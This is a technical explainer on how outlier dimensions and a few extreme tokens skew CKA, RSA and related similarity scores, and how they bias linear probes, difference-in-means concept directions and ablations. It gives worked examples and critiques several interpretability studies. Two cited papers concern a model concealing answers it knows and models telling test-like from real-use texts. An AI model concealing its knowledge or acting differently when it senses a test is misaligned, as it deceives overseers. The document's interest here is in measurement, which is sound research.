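Suppose that n inputs, which may be tokens, sentences or images, pass through two networks. Let X hold the hidden states from one network, with a row for each input and a column for each coordinate, and let Y hold those from the other. Linear CKA takes three steps:

1. Subtract each column's mean from X and from Y.
2. Compute K = XXᵀ and L = YYᵀ. Each is a table with n rows and n columns, and K(a, b) is the dot product of inputs a and b in the first network.
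3. Multiply the matching entries of K and L, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two tables.

CKA(X, Y) = Σ K(a, b) L(a, b) / (√Σ K(a, b)² · √Σ L(a, b)²)

The sums run over all pairs of inputs, so CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, each written out as one long vector. Rotating or uniformly rescaling either representation does not change the score. Papers often write the same formula using the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which is the sum in the numerator multiplied by a constant.

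The entries of K contain products of two activations, and the numerator of CKA multiplies entries of K and L together, so activations enter it to the fourth power. A coordinate that is ten times as large as its neighbours in both networks therefore contributes 10,000 times as much to the numerator as they do.

Principal components make this weighting explicit. Let λᵢ be the variance of X along its i-th principal component, and let μⱼ be the variance of Y along its j-th. Each input has a score along each component. Let rᵢⱼ be the correlation, across the n inputs, between the scores on component i of X and those on component j of Y. Then

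CKA(X, Y) = Σᵢⱼ λᵢ μⱼ rᵢⱼ² / (√Σᵢ λᵢ² · √Σⱼ μⱼ²)

Each pair of principal components, one from each representation, adds its squared correlation to the numerator of linear CKA, weighted by the product of the two variances. A direction that has variance λ in both representations contributes λ². A shared direction with 100 times the variance of another therefore contributes 10,000 times as much.

An outlier dimension affects CKA only through its variance, because CKA first centers each dimension, which removes constant offsets. The outlier's coordinate also doesn't matter. CKA treats dimension 308 in BERT and dimension 588 in RoBERTa as the same direction to the extent that their activations rise and fall on the same inputs.

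### Two worked cases

Suppose a representation has 100 ordinary directions with variance 1 each and one outlier direction with variance 100, so the outlier holds half of the total variance. Assume the sample is large enough for chance correlations between unrelated directions to be negligible.

In the shared-outlier case, two representations have this structure and agree on the outlier direction, but their ordinary directions are completely unrelated. Only the outlier contributes to the numerator:

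CKA = 100² / (100² + 100 · 1²) = 10,000 / 10,100 = 0.99

The score suggests that the representations are nearly identical, although they agree on one direction out of 101.

In the extra-outlier case, the two representations have exactly the same 100 ordinary directions, and one of them also has an outlier that is unrelated to anything in the other. The ordinary directions now contribute 100 to the numerator. The size of the table is √100 = 10 for the representation without the outlier and √10,100 = 100.5 for the one with it:

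CKA = 100 / (10 · 100.5) = 0.10

The score suggests that the representations have little in common, although one contains a perfect copy of the other.

The outlier does not need to hold half of the variance. In the shared-outlier case, if the outlier holds a share s of the variance and k ordinary directions divide the rest equally, the score is

CKA = s² / (s² + (1 − s)²/k)

With k = 100, a shared direction with only 9% of the variance gives a score of 0.5, and one with 30% gives 0.95. In the extra-outlier case, an unrelated direction with 9% of the variance lowers the score from 1 to 0.71.

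These shares are realistic for language models. In models with very large activations in their middle layers, Li and Subramani found that one or two components explained 50% to 90% of the variance in those layers. In other models, explaining the same share took hundreds of components. The share also depends on which tokens are included. In Delisle and Tan's figures for Llama-3.1-8B, PC1's share falls from 97% to 3% when the first position of each text is excluded. If two models shared only that direction and each had 100 other directions of equal variance, their CKA would be above 0.999 with the first position and about 0.09 without it.

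Different models may plausibly share outliers too, since the dominant dimensions that Timkey and van Schijndel plotted tend to take extreme values on the same tokens in each model. Two models that both have outlier values at full stops or at the first position will have a high CKA even if they represent words quite differently.

### The same cases in RSA

RSA came from neuroscience, where researchers used it to compare brain activity with behaviour and with models. For each system, it builds a representational dissimilarity matrix, which lists the distance between every pair of inputs. The similarity of two systems is the correlation between their matrices. This is typically Pearson's correlation, according to *Blackbox meets blackbox* (2019), which applied RSA to language models and brain scans.

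The choice of distance matters. With squared Euclidean distance, the entry for inputs a and b is Σᵢ (xₐᵢ − x_bᵢ)², and a direction with variance λ contributes an average of 2λ to it. RSA ignores this average, because a correlation only depends on how entries differ from one another. If the values are normally distributed, the direction's contribution varies across pairs with a variance of 8λ². The factor of 8 cancels in the correlation, and the score is

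RSA = Σ λᵢ μᵢ / (√Σ λᵢ² · √Σ μᵢ²)

where the sum in the numerator runs over the directions that the representations share. This is the same expression as for CKA, so the two worked cases again give 0.99 and 0.10. Taking the square root, which gives ordinary Euclidean distance, changes the scores only to about 0.98 and 0.14.

For other distributions, CKA and RSA can differ. They are exactly equivalent if the researcher uses squared Euclidean distances, centers each distance table by subtracting its row and column means, and compares the tables with cosine similarity instead of correlation. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) confirmed this equivalence numerically. They also found that without centering, CKA and two common versions of RSA were mostly independent, so a high score on one did not guarantee a high score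 on the other.

Many RSA studies use correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two activation vectors. *Higher-order Comparisons of Sentence Encoder Representations* (2019) prefers it because it normalizes the mean and variance of each activity pattern. But this normalization, like the one in cosine similarity, leaves an outlier as large as before relative to the other coordinates. An outlier with exactly the same value for every input does less harm here than in a study of raw cosine scores, because it shrinks all the distances by about the same factor, which does not affect the correlation between two distance tables. An outlier that varies between inputs still distorts the RSA score.

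The problem extends beyond coordinates with extreme values. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) used RSA with Euclidean distance to compare small feed-forward networks whose computations were known. Some computed simple linear features, and others computed whether a sum was odd or even, which is harder. Two networks that both computed the odd-or-even function, over two sets of features, looked less similar to each other than each did to a network that computed only linear features. The paper concludes that RSA can mislead when some features drive a representation more than others.

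### A few extreme tokens

Outlier dimensions are columns of X. A few outlier tokens, which are extreme rows of X, can have the same effect even if every other row is ordinary.

Two unrelated representations with variance 1 in each of 100 directions, measured on 1,000 tokens, have a CKA of about 0.09, which is above zero because the sample is finite. A typical token has length √100 = 10. If the same token in both representations is replaced with a vector of length 100, CKA rises to about 0.5. The replacement adds a direction with variance 100²/1,000 = 10, along which both networks have a large score for that token and scores close to zero for the other 999. CKA is about 0.94 if the token has length 200, and exceeds 0.9999 at length 2,000, which is close to the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B. CKA rises even if the token's vectors point in unrelated directions in the two networks, because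 it depends only on which inputs are extreme. If only one representation has an extreme token, CKA falls towards zero.

In *On the Origins of the Block Structure Phenomenon in Neural Network Representations*, Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2022) found this effect in trained image networks. They studied long blocks of neighbouring layers whose representations were almost identical according to CKA, and traced these blocks to a small group of images with shared properties, such as background colour. These images dominated the first principal component. The dominant images differed between training runs, so the blocks from different runs did not match.

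*Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2023) studies the same weakness. *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe, 2024) summarizes this line of work as finding that CKA is sensitive to shifting a subset of the inputs, and that targeted changes can raise or lower it without changing what the network does.

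Soares, Gawade and colleagues (2026) show in *Scalable and Interpretable Representation Alignment with Ordinal Similarity* that a small share of outlying inputs can dominate CKA. They compared a set of representations with a copy in which they had moved 2% of the points in random directions, by increasing multiples of the average distance between points. They ran this test on 1,000 synthetic points in 50 dimensions and on 10,000 representations from an image transformer. CKA fell to nearly zero as the displacement grew, even though the other 98% of the points were identical, because the moved points added variance unrelated to the original set.

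In language models, the start-of-text token is the most likely source of this error. A researcher who pools all tokens from many texts includes it once per text. Two models that both have massive activations on that token will get a high CKA regardless of how they represent the remaining tokens.

### Experiments on the weight of the top components

Cloos and colleagues derived how CKA responds to a change in a single principal component, and compared it with normalized Bures similarity. The two measures differ mainly in how they add up the singular values of XᵀY, which measure the strength of the shared directions. CKA adds their squares, and normalized Bures similarity adds the values themselves:

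CKA = ‖XᵀY‖²_F / (‖XXᵀ‖_F · ‖YYᵀ‖_F)

NBS = ‖XᵀY‖_* / √(‖XXᵀ‖_* · ‖YYᵀ‖_*)

Here ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of squared singular values, and ‖·‖_* is their plain sum.

For the comparison, they took a dataset X and replaced the scores along component k with random noise of the same variance. They left everything else alone. In a large sample, noise is nearly uncorrelated with the original components, so component k drops out of the numerator:

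CKA ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ² / Σᵢ λᵢ²

NBS ≈ Σ_{i≠k} λᵢ / Σᵢ λᵢ

CKA therefore falls in proportion to the square of the component's variance, and normalized Bures similarity falls in proportion to the variance itself. Replacing the outlier direction from the worked cases with noise gives a CKA of 0.01 and a normalized Bures similarity of 0.50. Replacing one ordinary direction lowers CKA by 0.0001 and normalized Bures similarity by 0.005.

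The measured scores closely matched the formulas' predictions on five sets of electrode recordings from monkeys. This test included no language models, but the derivation uses only the variances of the components, so it applies to any table of activations.

In a second experiment in the same paper, Cloos and colleagues tested what a high score guarantees by gradually adjusting random noise to make it more similar to a set of recordings. As they did so, they measured how well the noise reproduced each principal component and whether a classifier could decode the animal's task from it. Optimizing CKA reproduced the top component first, and the low-variance components appeared only at very high scores. In one dataset, CKA approached 1 while the classifier still did worse than on the real recordings. When they replaced the recordings with random data that had the same component variances, they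 got nearly the same curves. The order in which components appeared therefore depended mainly on how the variance was distributed.

Other researchers tested the same property by deleting principal components. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) introduced the test in *Grounding Representation Similarity Through Statistical Testing*. According to Cloos and colleagues, it showed that CKA responded mainly to the top components, while a measure based on Procrustes alignment was more robust. Ebadulla, Gulati and Singh (2024) ran a similar test on the image classifier ResNet-18 in *Normalized Space Alignment*. They deleted a layer's principal components, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original. They counted the deletion as detected once a measure scored the damaged copy as more different from the original than a network trained from another random starting point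 was. Averaged over the first and last layers, CKA detected the deletion only after 99% of the components were gone.

That threshold was 96% for a measure that compares the topology of two point clouds, and 90.25% for the measure that Ebadulla and colleagues proposed, which averages the differences between matching distances. In the worked example, too, deleting all 100 ordinary directions and keeping only the outlier leaves a CKA of 0.995 with the original. The proposed measure also has a weakness, because it first divides all distances by the length of the longest vector. A single massive activation would therefore make every other distance tiny, along with the differences that the measure averages.

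### What debiased CKA corrects

A second, better-known problem with CKA is that it gives unrelated representations high scores when there are few inputs and many coordinates. This happens because the diagonal entries of K and L, which compare each input with itself, are large in any representation. They therefore add to the numerator even if the two networks have nothing in common.

For random data with p coordinates in one network, q in the other and N inputs, Murphy and colleagues cite an approximation that simplifies to

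CKA ≈ √(p / (p + N + 1)) · √(q / (q + N + 1))

Two unrelated random tables, each with 200 inputs and 4,096 coordinates, would score about 0.95 on ordinary CKA. The effect on real hidden states is usually smaller because their variance is concentrated in fewer directions. When Murphy and colleagues compared image networks with brain recordings, shuffling the recordings so that they no longer matched the images hardly changed the ordinary CKA score. Debiased CKA, which uses an estimate of HSIC that leaves out the diagonal, gave zero for the shuffled data.

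Debiasing does not change the score in either worked case. Both cases assume a sample large enough that the bias has vanished, and the weights λᵢμⱼ produce the scores of 0.99 and 0.10. Debiasing removes an error in estimating the score, but high-variance directions dominate because of how the score is defined.

Excluding the diagonal helps when the sample contains a single extreme token, because that token's huge product with itself lies on the diagonal. But if the sample contains several such tokens, their products with one another lie off the diagonal and the effect returns. A sample of 200 texts, each including its start-of-text token, has 200 · 199 = 39,800 such off-diagonal entries.

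Xiong, Zavatone-Veth and colleagues (2026), in *Centered Kernel Distance*, prove that CKA has no unbiased estimator when a study samples both inputs and neurons. They show that a related distance between the two tables can be estimated without bias, though they don't recommend any one measure over all others. The error bound for this distance depends on the largest fourth moment of the activations, which is the average fourth power of a neuron's deviation from its mean response. A model with 768 coordinates and one value of 2,000 has a fourth moment of about 2 · 10¹⁰, so the bound is too loose to be useful for massive activations.

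### Alternative measures

Researchers have proposed several measures that weight directions differently. The table gives their approximate values in the two worked cases, assuming large samples and normally distributed values.

| Measure | Only the outlier is shared | Everything except the outlier is shared |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 0.99 | 0.10 |
| RSA, squared Euclidean distance | 0.99 | 0.10 |
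| RSA, Euclidean distance | 0.98 | 0.14 |
| Triplet similarity index (0.5 = unrelated) | 0.89 | 0.59 |
| Normalized Bures similarity | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Angular Procrustes score | 0.33 | 0.50 |
| Mean squared canonical correlation | 0.01 | 1.00 |

**Procrustes measures** rotate one representation to align it as closely as possible with the other and score the remaining difference. The normalized Bures similarity (NBS) is the cosine of the resulting angle, and Cloos and colleagues convert the angle to a score with 1 − (2/π) · arccos(NBS). Components are weighted in proportion to their variance, not its square, so an outlier with half of the variance gets half of the weight. Near 1, the arccosine makes the score more sensitive to small components, which is useful if they carry information but a drawback if they are mostly noise. In one dataset, Cloos and colleagues found that a high Procrustes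 score implied a high CKA but not the reverse. The scores are hard to interpret in isolation. In one set of recordings, a score above 0.5 was enough to indicate that a dataset encoded the task variables, while another set required more than 0.8.

Canonical correlation analysis finds pairs of directions, one from each representation, whose scores correlate most strongly, regardless of how much variance they have. An outlier therefore counts as only one direction among many. But noise directions count just as much as meaningful ones, and the method finds perfect correlations in any data once there are as many coordinates as inputs. Murphy and colleagues note that CKA became popular partly because older measures, including canonical correlation, failed to match corresponding layers of networks that differed only in their random initialization. Some weighting by variance is therefore useful,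 but squared weights give outliers too much influence.

**Linear prediction** fits a regression from one representation to the other and reports the proportion of variance explained. The result depends on the direction. In the extra-outlier case, the representation with the outlier predicts the other one perfectly, while the reverse prediction explains only half of the variance. Qian and Pehlevan (2025), in *Discovering Alternative Solutions Beyond the Simplicity Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained networks to solve a task differently from a reference network by penalizing similarity to it. Penalizing CKA or RSA would have allowed a trivial solution, in which the new network copies the reference and adds large, irrelevant activity until the score approaches zero. They instead penalized the new network's ability to predict the reference, which extra activity can't reduce.

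**Rank-based measures** compare only the order of distances, not their size. The triplet similarity index of Soares and colleagues is the proportion of triplets (a, b, c) for which a is closer to the same point, b or c, in both representations. A related index uses quadruplets and compares the distances within two pairs. Unrelated representations score about 0.5 whatever the sample size or number of coordinates, which makes the scores easier to interpret than CKA scores. About 18,400 random triplets are enough to estimate the index to within 0.01 with 95% confidence.

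Rank-based measures protect well against extreme tokens. If only 2% of 1,000 points change, at least 94% of the triplets contain no changed point, so the triplet index cannot fall below 0.94. It stayed close to that bound in the experiment where CKA fell to nearly zero. But an outlier dimension changes every point, so the bound then allows any score from 0 to 1. In the shared-outlier case, the outlier determines the order of most distances, and the index is about 0.89 even though 100 of the 101 directions are unrelated. Ranks also discard real differences in scale. Soares and colleagues give an example with two distant pairs of points in which one pair moves closer together, and the triplet index remains at 1.

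**Neighbour-based measures** count how many of an input's nearest neighbours are the same in both representations. They also fell to near zero in the 2% experiment, even though they ignore large distances. Soares and colleagues attribute this to the use of dot products to find neighbours, because a single very long vector can become a neighbour of many other points. The results also depend on the number of neighbours counted. These measures can miss a large rearrangement in which a whole cluster moves together, or a small one in which points within a cluster swap places.

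A researcher probably wants a low score when two representations share only the outlier and a high score when they share everything except the outlier. Canonical correlation is the only measure in the table that gives both, and it does so by dropping variance weighting. One can also keep CKA and shrink the outlier beforehand, for example by standardizing each coordinate.

### Language-model studies that rely on CKA or RSA

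Many recent studies of language models use linear CKA as their main measure. Two 2026 studies by the same researchers show which conclusions depend on the distribution of variance.

In *The System Prompt Illusion*, Usama and Chang (2026) compared the hidden states of 17 models on the same queries with and without a system prompt. They counted a layer as changed if the CKA between the two fell below 0.95. Prompts that assigned a persona changed 50.3% of layers on average, while safety instructions changed 7.3%. Usama and Chang concluded that models register safety instructions but hardly act on them.

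The worked cases show why the threshold needs a check. If PC1 holds 30% of the variance and stays the same, a system prompt could replace 100 other directions entirely and CKA would still be about 0.95. The study justifies the threshold by splitting the data for identical prompts into halves, whose CKA averaged 0.997 with a spread of 0.003. But this measures only noise. An outlier would keep that score high too. (The paper puts the threshold about 300 standard deviations below this average, while the reported figures imply about 16.)

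The study bounds 1 − CKA at about 2‖E‖²_F / ‖XᵀX‖_F, where E is the change in the hidden states. If one direction dominates the variance, it also dominates the denominator, so a change of a given size has less effect on CKA.

The differences between models fit this concern. In Qwen-2.5-7B, where PC1 holds nearly all the variance even without the first position, 17.9% of layers changed. The share was highest in OLMo-2-7B, at 68.8%, and that model has no massive activations. Alternatively, system prompts may really affect Qwen models less. Recomputing CKA after removing PC1 could distinguish the two explanations.

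Some of the study's other evidence is less affected by this problem. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the hidden states at the layers with the lowest CKA changed the output more than replacing them at the layers with the highest CKA, so the ranking of layers within a model is informative. However, a linear classifier could identify the type of prompt at every layer, including those classified as unchanged based on CKA. Usama and Chang interpret this as evidence that the model recognizes the prompt without restructuring its computation. The classifier would also succeed if the prompt changed low-variance directions that mattered to the model.

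Their other study, *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), compared different models on 800 reasoning problems. It used hidden states at the last input token, so the start-of-text spikes do not enter directly. CKA between models was higher on problems that most of them got wrong (0.897) than on those most got right (0.830). CKA was 0.875 in the layers before a classifier could predict whether the answer would be correct, and 0.274 in later layers. A count of shared nearest neighbours also found more similarity on the hard problems than on the easy ones, so that difference is less likely to come only from CKA's squared weights.

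Shared outliers may instead explain the drop in CKA between earlier and later layers. Llama and Qwen models cancel their extreme values near the end of the network, so an outlier shared between models would raise CKA in the middle layers and then disappear. This would apply only to models whose outliers vary between problems at the last token. Reporting PC1's share of the variance at each layer and for each group of problems, and repeating the comparison without PC1, would test this explanation.

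The small sample may also bias the results. The group of hardest problems contains 201 inputs, far fewer than the number of coordinates in most of the models, and the study's CKA formula doesn't correct for this. Randomly initialized models had a CKA of 0.864 with one another, compared with 0.612 for trained models. Usama and Chang attribute the random models' higher CKA to the architecture, but small-sample bias may account for some of it.

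RSA studies that compare language models with brains face the extra-outlier problem, since brain recordings have no coordinate that corresponds to a model's outlier. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla (2025), in *Shared Representations in Brains and Models Reveal a Two-Route Cortical Organization*, compared 37 vision and language models with the brain activity of eight people who looked at photographs. The language models received captions of the photographs. Their distance tables correlated with those of one region on the side of the brain, which responds to people and movement, but had correlations near or below zero with those of early visual areas. Earlier studies with sentence-similarity models had found a match in some of these visual regions. Marcos-Manchón and Fuentemilla attribute the difference to how such models organize sentences by meaning. Sentence-similarity training can also shrink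 outliers, as it did in the last layer of multilingual S-BERT, and this alone could raise the correlation. Comparing the correlations before and after removing the outliers would show how much of the difference this explains.

Direct comparisons of this kind on language-model states are rare. *LastOPD* (2026), a paper on training a small model to imitate a larger one, makes one. It computes linear CKA between every layer of the two models on 200 texts of up to 512 tokens, then repeats the calculation after removing the 1% of coordinates with the largest average magnitude in each model. The largest coordinate in each of its five models was 32 to 83 times the median, and two models from the same family shared 93% of their top coordinates. With that much overlap, the shared-outlier case can arise between related models.

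*How Perturbations Propagate* (2026) studies how language models react to altered inputs. For its main measurement, it ranks coordinates by their variance on the unaltered inputs and removes the top five from both sets of hidden states before computing CKA. Variance is a better criterion than magnitude for CKA, because ranking by magnitude can select coordinates that are large only because of a constant offset, which has no effect on the score. Removing the same five coordinates from both sets keeps the comparison fair, though an outlier that appears only after the alteration would remain.

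## How outlier dimensions bias linear probes and concept directions

A linear probe is a linear classifier that a researcher trains on a model's hidden states to test whether a property, such as a word's tense or the truth of a statement, can be read from them. It gives each hidden state x a score

w · x + b = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b

where w has one weight for each coordinate and b is a constant called the intercept. With two classes, the sign of the score gives the prediction. Many papers also treat w as a concept direction, which they compare with other directions, remove from the hidden states or add to them to change the model's output. In CKA and RSA, the variance of a direction fixes how much it counts. Training sets a probe's weights, so a probe can give an outlier dimension almost no influence, but common training methods often don't lead to that result.

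### What rescaling leaves unchanged

Standardization replaces each coordinate xᵢ with zᵢ = (xᵢ − μᵢ)/σᵢ, where μᵢ and σᵢ are its mean and standard deviation. A linear probe with weights wᵢ on the raw activations gives every input the same score as a probe with weights σᵢwᵢ and an adjusted intercept on the standardized ones, so standardization doesn't change whether a linear classifier can separate two classes. When the classes overlap, logistic regression trained to convergence without a penalty on the weights also learns the same classifier from either version.

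Hidden states often have more coordinates than a probe's training set has examples. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), for example, trains each probe on about 480 activations with 2,560 coordinates. With so few examples, a linear classifier can fit almost any labels perfectly, and infinitely many weight vectors do so. The regularization penalty or the optimizer determines which of these vectors training finds, and the result depends on the scale of the coordinates.

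### The weight penalty

Most probes are trained with an L2 penalty, which adds a multiple of Σ wᵢ² to the loss to discourage large weights. In the toy example, the outlier's standard deviation is 30 times that of an ordinary coordinate. For a change of one standard deviation to move the score by 1, an ordinary coordinate needs a weight of 1, while the outlier needs only 1/30. The outlier therefore adds 900 times less to the penalty, so the penalty favors probes that rely on it.

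High-variance coordinates can dominate the score because they contribute least to the penalty. *Temporal Preference Concepts* gives the opposite reason for standardizing, that these coordinates dominate the penalty, but standardization is the right remedy in either case.

To see the effect on accuracy, suppose that the averages of the two classes differ by 0.2 standard deviations in every coordinate. The raw gap is 0.2 in each ordinary coordinate and 6 in the outlier. Each coordinate is equally informative, and together they can identify the class 99.7% of the time. Ridge regression, which fits the class labels by least squares with an L2 penalty of strength λ, has an exact solution. With n examples, two equally large classes and uncorrelated coordinates, the weights are proportional to

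wᵢ ∝ gapᵢ / (σᵢ² + λ/n)

The table shows the results for a large, normally distributed sample, with the threshold halfway between the class averages. The second column gives the outlier's share of the variance in scores within a class.

| Penalty λ/n | Outlier's share of score variance | Accuracy on raw activations |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.13% | 99.7% |
| 10 | 13% | 99.6% |
| 100 | 92% | 82% |
| 1,000 | 99.7% | 60% |
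| Approaching infinity | 99.9% | 57% |

On standardized activations, the accuracy is 99.7% in every row, because the penalty shrinks all the weights by the same factor.

These penalties are strong relative to the ordinary coordinates' variance of 1. In LLaMA2-7B, the median activation magnitude is 0.2, which implies a variance of about 0.09 if the values are normally distributed, so a penalty about a tenth as large would shrink the ordinary weights just as much. If activation scale changes with depth, a fixed penalty also has a different effect in each layer, which can make a property look easier to read in one layer than in another.

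Probes on standardized activations still need a suitable penalty. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) tested several penalty strengths on standardized activations from small sequence models. On a task with 11 classes and 64,000 training examples, changing C, the inverse of the penalty strength, from 1 to 1/n reduced probe accuracy at one layer from 0.978 to 0.418. A strong penalty can therefore make information look absent even without an outlier. On raw activations, the same penalty would suppress the ordinary coordinates and largely spare the outlier.

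A constant offset does little harm if the probe has an unpenalized intercept to absorb it. The ridge formula that Li and Subramani use has no intercept. In such a probe, a coordinate fixed at 100 can act as the intercept, since a weight of 0.01 shifts every score by 1 and adds only 0.0001 to the penalty. The probe then gives the outlier weight even if the outlier is unrelated to the property.

### Step size and early stopping

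Gradient descent has a similar bias even without a penalty. The gradient for each weight is proportional to the coordinate's values, so the probe learns weights on coordinates with a large spread faster. With squared error and centered, uncorrelated coordinates, each step of size η multiplies the remaining error in weight i by 1 − ησᵢ², where σᵢ² is the variance of coordinate i. Training diverges if η exceeds 2 divided by the largest variance.

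In the toy example, a step size of 1/900 sets the outlier's weight correctly in a single step. The ordinary weights cover about 10% of the distance to their final values in 100 steps and 63% in 900, so stopping early has much the same effect as a strong penalty. Without centering, the outlier's average square is 10,900, which requires a smaller step size and slows the ordinary weights further.

The Adam optimizer reduces this imbalance but does not remove it. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, so all weights change by roughly the same amount per step. But changing the outlier's weight by that amount still moves the score 30 times as much as changing an ordinary coordinate's weight.

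In *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving*, Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that take both images and text represent features of a traffic scene, such as a pedestrian's presence. They standardized the coordinates because the variances differed substantially between layers, which could make probes harder to optimize in some layers than in others. They also tried learning rates from 0.0001 to 0.5 and kept the one that did best on validation data. Jiang allowed up to 10,000 iterations and discarded any result for which a layer's probe had not converged, so early stopping could not affect the reported accuracies.

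### Difference-in-means directions and the covariance correction

Many researchers obtain a concept direction without training a classifier. They average the hidden states of each class and subtract one average from the other:

θ = μ⁺ − μ⁻

Papers call this the difference-in-means or mass-mean direction. A constant offset cancels out because it appears in both averages, but every other difference between the averages keeps its raw size. When the two classes are equally large, ridge regression approaches this direction as its penalty grows, so it corresponds to the last row of the table. The outlier's entry is 6, against 0.2 for an ordinary coordinate. The score multiplies each entry by its coordinate's value, so a change of one standard deviation moves the score by 180 in the outlier and by 0.2 in an ordinary coordinate. Accuracy is 57%, although 99.7% is possible on this data.

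Linear discriminant analysis corrects for this by multiplying the difference by the inverse of Σ, the covariance matrix within the classes:

θ_LDA = Σ⁻¹(μ⁺ − μ⁻)

If the coordinates are uncorrelated, this divides each gap by the coordinate's variance. The outlier's weight becomes 6/900 = 0.0067, and a change of one standard deviation in any coordinate moves the score by 0.2, as in the first row of the table. Standardizing the activations before taking the difference gives the same result in the toy example. The full correction also accounts for correlations, so it works even when the outlier direction is a mixture of coordinates.

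The correction requires much more data, since Σ has about 2.7 million separate entries for a model with 2,304 coordinates. If there are fewer examples than coordinates, the estimated matrix has no inverse. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) avoid the problem by applying the correction only within the 200 largest principal components. They say they had too few examples relative to the 2,304 coordinates, although they report 10,000 per concept.

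They use the corrected direction only to measure accuracy. They use the raw difference to trace which parts of the model produce a concept, because earlier work had found that raw differences influence model outputs more than logistic-regression directions do. The accuracy figures and the traced mechanisms therefore describe different directions, and an outlier could contribute much of the traced score while having little effect on the reported accuracy. The average raw toxicity score at the layer they selected was 102.5 in Gemma-2-2B and 0.43 in Llama-3.2-1B, a difference they attribute to scale.

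*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (2026) compares a model's hidden states on the possible answers to recover an answer that the model knows but conceals. For models with massive activations, the method standardizes each coordinate over the answer options in the fitting data before taking the difference in means. On Gemma 3, standardizing raised the recognition score from 0.389 with raw activations to 0.735. Extreme values appear in every token's vector in Gemma 3, so leaving out the first token would not have solved the problem. Logistic regression on the standardized activations gave similar results, which suggests that the poor raw result came mostly from scale rather than from the use of class averages.

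*Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples* (Tyagi and Heimersheim, 2025) includes a related method, which scores a hidden state by its cosine similarity to one class average minus its cosine similarity to the other. How much an outlier affects this score depends on the outlier's mean. In the toy example, where the mean is 100, the outlier makes up nearly the whole length of both class averages, so the gap between the classes in that dimension almost cancels in the subtraction. The ordinary coordinates then determine the score, and the accuracy is close to 99.7%. If the outlier's mean were zero, the gap would not cancel, and the accuracy would be 57%, the same as for the difference in means.

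### Cosine similarity between two directions

Researchers often compare concept directions by cosine similarity to test whether two models represent a concept alike, or whether two concepts are related. An outlier can dominate this comparison too. Suppose two concepts have unrelated gaps of typical size 0.2 in the ordinary coordinates, and both have a gap of 6 in the outlier. Their difference-in-means directions have a cosine similarity of 36/66.7 = 0.54. If the outlier's gap is 15, or half a standard deviation, the similarity is 0.88. The shared gap could come from something unrelated to either concept, such as more punctuation in both sets of positive examples.

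*Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) documents this instability in real models by comparing safety-related directions in a base model with those in a successor derived from it. For one model, the cosine similarity on raw activations ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on which part of the data was used to compute the directions. The paper attributes this variation to a few coordinates with very large values and does not interpret the raw similarities.

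Its main results instead divide both models' activations by the base model's standard deviations. Using each model's own standard deviations would express the two directions in slightly different units. The cosine similarity between directions therefore depends on the units, and two published values are comparable only if they use the same ones.

Scaling a direction to unit length does not reduce the influence of outlier dimensions, because it leaves the proportions between coordinates unchanged. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) normalizes the difference in mean activations between texts that resemble tests and texts that resemble real use. As a control, it draws random directions from a Gaussian distribution that matches the trained probe's statistics. If those statistics are only the overall mean and spread of the probe's entries, the random directions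 spread their weight over all coordinates, so the control cannot show whether the probe's performance depends on a single outlier dimension.

The difference in means is also a common steering vector, added to the hidden states to change a model's behaviour. Li and Subramani steered grammatical features such as tense and checked whether a trained probe then predicted the new feature. Steering was weaker in the middle layers of models whose variance collapses onto a few components there, although probe accuracy stayed high in those layers. A difference vector that points mostly along an outlier coordinate could explain this. However, steering also weakened sharply about three quarters of the way through DeBERTa-v3-Large, whose variance does not collapse, so outliers are unlikely to be the only cause.

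### Mapping a direction back from standardized space

A probe trained on standardized activations has weights w_z that apply only to standardized values. To use the probe on raw hidden states, the researcher must divide each weight by that coordinate's standard deviation:

w_h = w_z / σ (coordinate by coordinate)

The scores stay the same, up to a constant that the intercept absorbs. Researchers sometimes ablate the probe's direction, meaning they remove it from the hidden states, and measure how much the model's performance falls. Jiang points out that ablating w_z itself removes a direction other than the one the probe reads.

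The error can be large when there is an outlier. Suppose an outlier coordinate x₁ has a standard deviation of 30, an uncorrelated ordinary coordinate x₂ has a standard deviation of 1, and the standardized probe weights them equally, so that w_z = (1, 1). On raw activations the same probe is w_h = (1/30, 1), and its score has a standard deviation of 1.4. Ablating w_h from the raw activations makes the score exactly 0 for every input. Ablating w_z instead leaves a score of 0.48(x₂ − x₁), whose standard deviation is 14.5, about ten times what it was before the ablation.

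Dividing by σ to map the probe back increases the weights of coordinates that barely vary, so w_h can point along a direction in which the hidden states hardly vary. Ablating such a direction changes almost nothing, whether or not the model relies on the property. Jiang therefore computes the ratio of the hidden states' variance along the probe direction to their variance along random directions, and does not interpret a single-direction ablation if this ratio is below 3.

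This check failed for a Mamba-130M model fine-tuned to track whether the number of ones in a binary string is odd or even. The variance along the probe direction was on average no larger than along a random one, and ablating the probe direction reduced accuracy by only 0.02%. When Jiang removed about 255 directions found by successive probes, the model lost 89% of its accuracy above chance, compared with 1.3% for the same number of random directions.

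Outliers make the variance check harder to pass. In the toy example, the variance along a random direction averages 2.17, and more than half of that comes from the outlier. A mapped-back probe that gives equal standardized weight to all 768 coordinates has a variance of 1.00. That is only 0.46 times the random average, so the probe fails the check despite being 99.7% accurate.

Even a correctly mapped ablation doesn't remove the information. Jiang retrained probes after removing one direction, and 58 of 60 runs on small models stayed within 0.02 of their original accuracy. The probes could still detect the property from other directions, so ablating one of them doesn't show whether the model needs the property.

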